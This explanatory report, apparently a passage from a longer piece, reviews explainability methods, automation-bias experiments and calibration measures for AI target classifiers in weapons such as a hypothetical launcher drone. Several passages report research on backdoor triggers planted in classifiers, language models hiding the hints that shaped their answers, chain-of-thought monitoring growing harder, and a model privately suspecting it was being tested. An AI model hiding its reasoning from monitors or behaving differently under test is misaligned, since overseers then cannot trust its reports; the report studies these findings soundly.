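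### Randomising the weights

A saliency map can look convincing simply because it outlines the object, but a basic edge detector does the same with no connection to the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a test that replaces the network's weights, the internal numbers that hold everything it learned in training, with random numbers. The network can then no longer tell a launcher from a crane, so a map that depends on what it learned should change drastically.

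They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. One way to compare maps is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

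When the researchers randomised the upper layers of a large image classifier, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both methods as independent of the model's parameters and training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, so its maps largely redraw the picture's edges. An operator viewing such a map on the launcher drone's display would see a neatly outlined truck, whatever the classifier had responded to.

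Later work has mostly confirmed the result for methods that do not modify the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that do not modify gradients were sensitive to randomised weights. For one of them, integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to a newer type of image network designed to be easier to interpret, and the network's maps also changed a lot.

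The case against guided backpropagation is less settled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images used. It tested the method on specially built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network. When an image has one large object in the middle, a good map and an edge drawing may look alike. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) likewise reports that every method it compared passed on a simple synthetic data set.

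*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) comes closest to the launcher case, since a detector must find objects in a scene as well as name them. In its tests, the results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method, and varied between classes of object. A method that works for cars in one detector may therefore fail for launchers in another, so a buyer would have to repeat the test for the actual weapon.

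The random-weights test is also easy to pass. A map of pure noise would pass if the noise changed whenever the weights did. A stricter test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the classifier gets. However, the classifier may get worse because the altered images look unlike those it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the network on the altered images. If the deleted pixels carried the important information, even a retrained network should do badly. Several widely used methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than random at choosing which pixels to delete. Integrated gradients had responded properly to random weights, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still be a poor guide to which pixels matter.

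### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Much of this research took place alongside a military programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can give a user their reasons, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and help the user predict what they will do next. Helping a user predict a system's behaviour goes well beyond providing a coloured map of one truck.

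DARPA observed that the most accurate models tended to be the hardest to explain, so it backed three strategies for getting both accuracy and explanations: changing neural networks so that they learn more understandable features, building models with a readable structure, and probing an opaque model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The two test areas were intelligence analysis, where an analyst must sort through a machine's recommendations, and autonomous vehicles, where an operator must decide which tasks to give a vehicle.

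A team led by Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts that people understand and measured how the system's output changed. The team used these experiments to build a causal model, which it presented to users as a narrative. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the team's main user study, in which participants played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and its explanations. Participants could choose when to use the helper, which gave them a strong reason to learn where it was weak.

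The programme's evaluation plan compared versions of a system that gave full, partial or no explanations, with an ordinary unexplained system as a control. The evaluators would measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system and performed with it, and whether they trusted it appropriately. None of these measures tests faithfulness directly. A user who can predict a system's mistakes has presumably learned something true about it, but users can be satisfied with a false explanation.

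*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by Turek, the programme's last manager, reports the results. User studies with about 12,700 participants found that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough. A technique called Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence seen in training, raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on a set of aircraft pictures and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. These modest improvements run against the expected trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

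An attacker who tampers with a network's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the network give a wrong label whenever a certain pattern appears, such as a mark painted on a truck's roof. As of September 2020, a person using a tool from Carnegie Mellon University detected tampered classifiers better than automated systems did alone. Detecting backdoors may be the best military argument for explanation methods, because ordinary test pictures would not contain the attacker's pattern.

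In another study, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at predicting whether the patient actually had a collapsed lung. The explanations succeeded, because they were about the algorithm, but a radiologist who mistook the algorithm's diagnosis for the patient's actual condition could misdiagnose the patient.

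### Studying the mechanism inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a network's internal parts compute. It describes features, which are the patterns those parts represent, and the connections between them. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit that responded to cars in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Units for windows raised its activity when they fired near the top of its view, and units for wheels did so near the bottom. A similar account of the launcher classifier might show whether it combines "tube" and "wheels" or relies on "bare ground".

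In the next layer of the same network, however, the car feature was spread over several units that responded mainly to dogs. Networks often represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why superposition makes it hard to read a network like a computer program. Even with a perfect list of features, superposition creates strong connections between features that never occur together. These connections look like part of the mechanism but are irrelevant or even harmful to the network's performance. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list at length the problems the field had yet to solve.

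Some recent tools give useful information about a model without explaining its full mechanism. Some of them identify which concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers, such as the improved "lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. Others translate internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into text and the other to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. The rebuilt numbers captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not directly reward true sentences.

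The researchers then tested whether the sentences described anything that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, was completing a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit. At the end of the first line, the translated text already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's internal state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which is good evidence that the text had described a real plan. But the edit worked only about half the time. The translations also contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the model's input mentioned only the dynasty.

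The leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and it now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that turn internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in its working monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

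These laboratories study large language models. A drone's classifier may be far smaller, which could make it easier to analyze, but Olah's car feature shows that image networks have the same packing problem.

### Reasons that a language model states in words

A language model that helps to plan a mission can write out its reasons, such as "vehicle 12 is a launcher because it has eight wheels and a long tube". Many current models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. These written explanations are the easiest kind to read, but they may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

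One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a cause for its answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A, then asked new ones. The models became more likely to choose A, and the various biases tested lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a planted bias. Only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave plausible reasons for wrong answers.

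In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on some sets of science questions.

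Newer models trained to reason do better, but not well enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In military planning, a hint could be a line in the orders that reveals which answer the commander wants.

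Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete, because people have a chance to stop a bad plan if the model writes it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that developers should monitor reasoning for such signs alongside other safety methods, but warned that the ability to do so may be fragile. Developments in 2026 support this warning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

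Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translation tools to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translated text showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's own writing never mentioned the suspicion. The researchers caution that these percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The omission matters for weapons too, because test results are less informative if a system behaves differently when tested.

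### From one output to the next

If investigators have a faithful explanation of why the drone labelled a crane a launcher, they know what the score depended on, at least relative to the comparison the method used. For example, they might find that the folded boom raised the score and that the background hardly mattered. This can help them assign responsibility and fix the fault. However, they could not have learned from faithfulness alone that the label was wrong, because an explanation of a wrong label can be just as faithful as an explanation of a correct one.

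How much people can learn about the next truck from an explanation of one label depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues use the example of a model that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input, so one explanation applies to all future cases. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to another. The classifier may rely on shape for a truck in sunshine and on location for the same truck in snow, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first label would not help anyone predict the second.

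Engineers can collect explanations for many pictures of trucks, but they are then sampling again. If the model doesn't rely on the background in any of a large number of test pictures, they can calculate a statistical upper bound on how often it does, but that bound holds only for similar cases.

A faithful explanation is therefore better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. If it shows that the model based a correct label on bare ground, engineers have good reason to expect missed launchers on roads and false alarms in fields, and they can test for both before the next flight. An explanation that traces the label to the tube is reassuring about that truck but provides little evidence about the other 999 vehicles in the box.

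## Whether explanations help the people who use the system

Explanations are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out, so they are most useful to people with the time and means to act on a fault. If a tool shows that the launcher drone's classifier relies on bare ground, an engineer can spend weeks collecting pictures of launchers on roads and retraining the network.

A commander deciding whether to authorise a mission needs to know which terrain, weather and decoys tend to make the classifier fail in general. A heat map of one truck won't show that, though an engineer's summary of several hundred heat maps might. An investigator has months to work out why the weapon hit a particular truck, but depends on what the drone recorded. The operator cannot retrain anything and may have ten seconds to make a single decision, whether to abort. Most of the disagreement about explanations concerns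 the operator.

### Wood's argument, premise by premise

Wood argues that explanations are valuable to designers and troubleshooters but do little for the people who use a weapon in combat. The argument starts from weapons without AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, whose users only need to predict what the weapons will do. The argument seems right, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to require of the launcher drone.

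Wood's next premise is that most military AI is already simple enough to be transparent, and that opaque AI often makes decisions in which mistakes are unlikely to hurt the wrong people. Wood's example is a DARPA contest in which AI pilots outperformed humans in several aspects of dogfighting, where a jet is unlikely to mistake a civilian for its opponent. This premise was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Russia's V2U drone can use AI to pick targets on the ground. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that US forces reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. Maven relies partly on computer vision to identify targets. People still make the decisions with Maven, but both it and the V2U use learned components for a task in which errors can kill bystanders.

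Wood claims that users of opaque weapons need to predict the weapons' behaviour more than they need to explain it. If no human oversees the weapon during the mission, nobody is there to read an explanation. An explanation given before take-off would have to list every angle, temperature and kind of light that might matter, so it would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. The point about the mission is plainly true, but the point about take-off is weaker, because an engineer who has studied many explanations could tell the commander in one sentence that the drone confuses cranes with launchers in open fields.

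If an operator can intervene, Wood expects explanations either to omit the factor that matters or to take too long to read. Explanations can also mislead. Wood repeats Cynthia Rudin's example of a photograph of a dog, for which the heat map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks much like the one explaining "transverse flute". Wood thinks operators learn to predict a system by working with it, as owners learn to predict their dogs. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, but doubts that a stranger could do so from a written description. An animal psychologist could explain Buddy's behaviour better than Wood but would probably be worse at predicting it.

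The last premise is that explanations may create false confidence. Armed forces might assume that someone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully needs little training. Officials might also treat explainability as a formality to complete before they approve a weapon. Wood does not measure these effects.

The main weakness in the argument is that prediction without explanation may fail in new conditions. An operator who has watched the drone find launchers in 200 fields has no experience to draw on when the enemy starts parking them on roads, but one who knows that the classifier relies on bare ground can predict the failure. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, but this only gives operators reason to be wary wherever conditions are new, which in war is nearly everywhere. Still,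 an explanation helps only with the changes it covers. An operator who knows only about the bare ground might not foresee a failure in snow.

Wood's main historical example can also be read in more than one way. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and quotes an account that mentions "overconfidence in the abilities of the system". Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. Either reading supports Wood's argument that the crew could have avoided the disaster without understanding Aegis's internal workings. But Wood's reading suggests training crews to question such a system more, while Kahn and colleagues' account suggests training them to question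 it less.

### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that armed forces treat the person in charge of an opaque system as its handler, like a soldier who works with a combat assault dog, rather than as its user.

Handlers would join during the system's training, where they would see the data and the mistakes and try to trick or break the system. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, halt strikes that looked too dangerous, and be accountable for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. The launcher drone's handler, for example, might already have spent weeks hiding trucks under netting and learned which cranes the classifier misidentified.

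Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. One flaw can affect every drone that runs the same software, while a dog's mistake doesn't affect other dogs. Dogs err from fear or frenzy, whereas a classifier may err because of bad training data or electronic attack, so handlers would have to watch for different signs. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines that commanders want to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Wood suggests that handlers could bond with the software and treat the drone carrying it as replaceable.

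Other objections are harder to answer. Unlike a dog, a classifier can change overnight, because a software update can alter its mistakes and make a handler's months of familiarity misleading. A dog also shows hesitation in its posture and movement, whereas a drone may fly just as steadily towards a crane as towards a launcher. Handlers would need some other sign of doubt, such as a reliable measure of confidence. In 2024 Wood suggested a dedicated handler for each system or small group of linked systems, which would be difficult with thousands of cheap drones.

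Familiarity can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A handler who has seen few failures may therefore be poorly prepared to catch the next one. Wood's advice to try to break the system would help, at least for failures handlers can think of.

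Making handlers responsible settles who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't fully resolve Sparrow's worry about fairness, because a drone may still fail in a way that no training had revealed.

Wood is also less dismissive of explanations than in 2024. They could help a handler who already knows the system well or weaken that handler's instincts, and Wood accepts that only thorough experiments can show which.

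### Explanations combined with uncertainty

Researchers at IBM, universities and British and American defence laboratories made the opposing case earlier. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) consider a military coalition that forms quickly to meet a new threat. Its analysts use AI tools that belong to several countries, and which tools are available depends on the analysts' location and the state of the network. The analysts may have no time to get to know any of them. The tools were trained on data from earlier operations, so much of their input will be unlike that data, and the enemy may be trying to cause errors.

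Wood's remedy is unavailable under these conditions. Tomsett and colleagues propose that each output should instead come with an explanation, which helps show what the system has learned, and an estimate of uncertainty, which helps show what it has not. The user could then decide case by case how far to trust the system.

In their example, a camera service classifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that the model focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different kinds of vehicle, and infers that the label may be wrong. Later the model classifies a vehicle with a pattern that was not in its training data. It reports high epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge), so the analyst knows not to rely on the label. An explanation alone could mislead here, because the picture is so unlike the training data that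 the features the model responded to may be meaningless.

This is a good reply to Wood because the analyst learns from a single explanation what might take months to learn through familiarity. But it works only because the analyst knows a fact about camouflage that the model lacks. An analyst without that knowledge might see the same explanation as a sensible reason to accept the label. The example also assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the model detects unfamiliar pictures, and neither is guaranteed.

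Tomsett and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and their article reports no experiment to test whether real people would behave like the analyst. They also note that people reason badly with probabilities and often do better with frequencies, so "Of 100 labels like this, 20 are wrong" may work better on a display than "80% confidence".

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully, even when a person is formally in the loop. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

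*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested over-reliance in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer, then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot warned them that it was fallible.

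When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in an experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online version with 423. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% online. The 41% is worse than guessing, which is unsurprising because a machine that randomly contradicts people who are right 65% of the time will be wrong in about 65% of its contradictions. A more humanlike robot made only a small difference.

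These participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification. Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not easily discover that its advice was worthless. An operator in war often does not learn this either, but a trained one would normally know something about the system's test record. The experiments did not include explanations. The researchers suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, which reduced over-reliance in a study of meal planning.

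Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed a much larger group of civilians, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

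How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on how familiar they were with AI. The estimated probability of switching was 19% for the least familiar, 29% for those with middling familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, but the pattern fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. It also somewhat supports Wood's worry about operators with only general training.

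Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may be part of the reason, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also took part about two years or more after the civilians, and AI became much more familiar in between. The experiment had them identify aircraft in an online survey, which is far less stressful than doing so under fire.

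In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

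After three months, the cadets were about as open to moral advice from a robot as from a person, and many shifted toward whichever advice came last. This doesn't show that they trusted the robot too much, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Tossell and colleagues also had no comparison group that had just met the robot, so they could not measure the effect of familiarity. But the result gives no sign that working closely with a machine makes people resist its advice, which handlers would sometimes need to do.

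### Accuracy and agreement

Neither of the experiments with cadets tested explanations, so the evidence on whether explanations help comes mostly from civilians. Interpreting much of it requires distinguishing between being right more often and agreeing with the machine more often. Suppose a classifier labels 100 trucks and gets 70 right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 55 of the right labels and 13 of the wrong ones. The operator also rejects the other 17 wrong labels, and so judges 72 trucks correctly. With explanations, the operator accepts 60 of the right labels and 18 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 12 wrong labels. Agreement rises from 68 trucks to 78, but the operator still judges 72 correctly.

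Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public. They judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, using predictions from the language model GPT-4o that were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

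The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they raised agreement with the model by a small, statistically significant amount, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is fairly good evidence for Wood's premise about false confidence, although a language model wrote the explanations and nobody checked whether they were faithful. Unlike Tomsett's analyst, the participants also had no special knowledge of their subject (incomes or schools), so they had little basis for spotting a bad reason.

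Other results are mixed. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that people shown explanations sometimes defer blindly to the AI, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. It adds that people who lack expertise in a task are more likely to over-rely on the machine, and that human-machine teams often do no better than the machine alone. DARPA's user studies found that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough. Explanations can therefore help, but whether they do seems to depend heavily on the kind of explanation and the user's own knowledge.

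The evidence for showing uncertainty is somewhat better. In a 2024 experiment that drew on the same cases as the 2026 one, Marusich and other colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw a measure of the model's uncertainty than when they saw its prediction alone. An operator who knows nothing about camouflage can still use such a measure to decide which labels to check more carefully.

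However, people do not always interpret uncertainty displays correctly. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 196 German-speaking civilians. Of these, 100 saw a visual display of the handwritten digits on which two models were uncertain. The first model was uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be, and the second about clear ones. Participants rated the first model as more trustworthy. Those who saw the display were no more satisfied with it than the other 96 were with plain accuracy figures. The study measured participants' ratings rather than their decisions.

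The sensible model also marked far fewer digits as uncertain. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 based it on the amount of uncertainty and only 29 on whether the individual marks made sense. Anyone who prefers the model with fewer marks would also prefer a model that marked few digits because it was overconfident.

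## Defining and measuring calibrated uncertainty

Users can't tell from such a display whether a model is overconfident, but testers can find out by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Nobody can check a classifier's calibration from its label for one truck, because that label is either right or wrong. Calibration describes a classifier on a particular collection of cases, and the same classifier may be calibrated on one collection and not on another.

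### Calibration and accuracy

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. In the drone's area, 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers. A program that ignored the camera and reported a 1% chance of "launcher" for every vehicle would be calibrated, because 1% of them are launchers. But it would give a bus, a crane and a launcher the same score. If it had to choose a label, it would label every vehicle "other vehicle" with 99% confidence and be right 99% of the time without finding a single launcher. A useful classifier must also give launchers higher scores than other vehicles.

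A classifier can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but always reports 99.9% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors.

*Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) tested six ways of asking GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images, for its confidence about 500 pictures of targets. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93% across the six, but calibration varied much more. Asking for a probability gave the best calibration, while asking for a score gave the highest accuracy and the fewest confident mistakes. The researchers chose the score because their search ends as soon as the system is confident enough, so a confident mistake would end it at the wrong object.

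### The expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, for example from 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, ignoring its sign. They then average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

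where n_m is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the total.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 outputs at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.7, of which 65 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Each bin holds half of the outputs, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, which means the stated confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. The classifier is overconfident in both bins, but an equally underconfident one would also score 0.075. The difference matters greatly for a weapon, because overconfidence can lead to an attack on the wrong truck and underconfidence to a missed launcher.

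Binning can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose one bin holds 100 outputs at 0.81 confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 at 0.89, of which 80 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. Narrower bins that separated the two groups would give an error of 0.09.

Average calibration error also gives little information about rare cases. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. The network labelled 97.9% of the test images correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.011, but in its worst bin confidence and accuracy differed by 0.66. That bin can't have held more than about 56 of the 3,502 test images, because a larger one would have pushed the average higher.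 Chance may explain part of the gap in such a small sample, and Lee and Kim prefer the average as their main measure for this kind of reason. But a weapon could still cause a disaster if it were badly wrong about 1% of vehicles.

Image backgrounds can inflate a network's test results. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR and got 99.1% accuracy. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network trained the same way still got 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. The ground around each vehicle was evidently a strong clue. A low calibration error on MSTAR may therefore partly reflect how well the background predicts the label in that dataset.

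A model can also get a low calibration error by labelling very little. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested software for search-and-rescue robots that outlines objects and terrain in camera images. Its calibration error fell from 0.448 on simulated images to 0.035 on real ones, but the share of pixels it labelled also fell, from 6% to 1%. The pixels it labelled in the real images were evidently easy ones, since it was correct on 98.5% of those the researchers could score. They recommend reporting the share of the scene that a model labels alongside its calibration error.

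To measure calibration, testers must decide which detections count as correct. An object detector draws a box around each object, and by convention the box is correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by their combined area, is at least 0.5. This test works badly for people seen from a drone in infrared, who may cover only 4 by 12 pixels. A box of the right size that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has a ratio of 0.30. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, found that 83.8% of the boxes that failed the overlap test and had no other person nearby passed a test based on distance. When they trained a detector to match its confidence to the overlap test, its calibration got worse, because the training lowered its confidence in boxes that were practically on target. Training with the distance test gave better results.

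### Noise in the scene and lack of knowledge

A classifier may be unsure for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observation. Radar images contain a grainy pattern called speckle, as well as shadows that could belong to several shapes. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for turning radar images into ordinary-looking pictures, treats both as aleatoric. If a distant launcher and a distant crane produce the same few dozen grey pixels, no amount of extra training will let the classifier tell them apart.

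Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the enemy brings in a new kind of launcher that none of the training pictures show, the classifier has no sound basis for a label, even if the camera's picture is perfectly sharp. More training data would help. The distinction matters in flight because a closer look can reduce noise, but a second sharp picture of an unknown vehicle won't help much.

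Shaya's experiments include a military version of this problem. An air force usually has reference radar images of most vehicles from most angles, with some gaps. Shaya simulated this with 40 civilian vehicle models, 10 of which had no training images at the angle used in the test. When the nearest angle in training was 45° away, the network correctly identified 9% of the images of those 10 models. It assigned 89.5% of them to one of the 30 models it had seen at the test angle. It did better (22.4%) when no model had training images at that angle. The network had apparently learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of the 30.

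Shaya calls these mistakes "confident", but the reported results are labels, not confidence scores, so they show only that the network's labels were wrong. The proposed remedy is sensible whether or not the network was confident. A radar system records the angle from which it took an image, so it can compare that angle with the closest reference angle for each vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

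### Temperature scaling and other corrections

An overconfident network often needs only a simple correction. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, works as follows. Engineers train the network and then leave its weights alone. They run it on labelled validation pictures that they kept out of training and record the raw numbers z that it produces before the softmax formula. They then choose one positive number, the temperature T, that makes the correct labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log(score of the correct label). From then on, the software divides every raw number by T:

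score for label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Raw numbers of 3 for "launcher" and 1 for "other vehicle" give "launcher" a score of 0.88 without temperature scaling and 0.73 with T = 2. The label with the highest score stays the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It can still change what a weapon does, since 0.73 would no longer exceed a threshold of 0.8.

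Temperature scaling needs some errors in the validation data to fit T well. In Lee and Kim's main test, the network classified every validation image correctly, so the fitting procedure cut T to 0.03, which multiplied the network's raw outputs by more than 30. The calibration error on the test images rose from 0.011 to 0.021. This is almost exactly the network's error rate, which is what one would expect if its confidence had risen to nearly 100% on every image. On a second, badly overconfident network, temperature scaling only reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.169.

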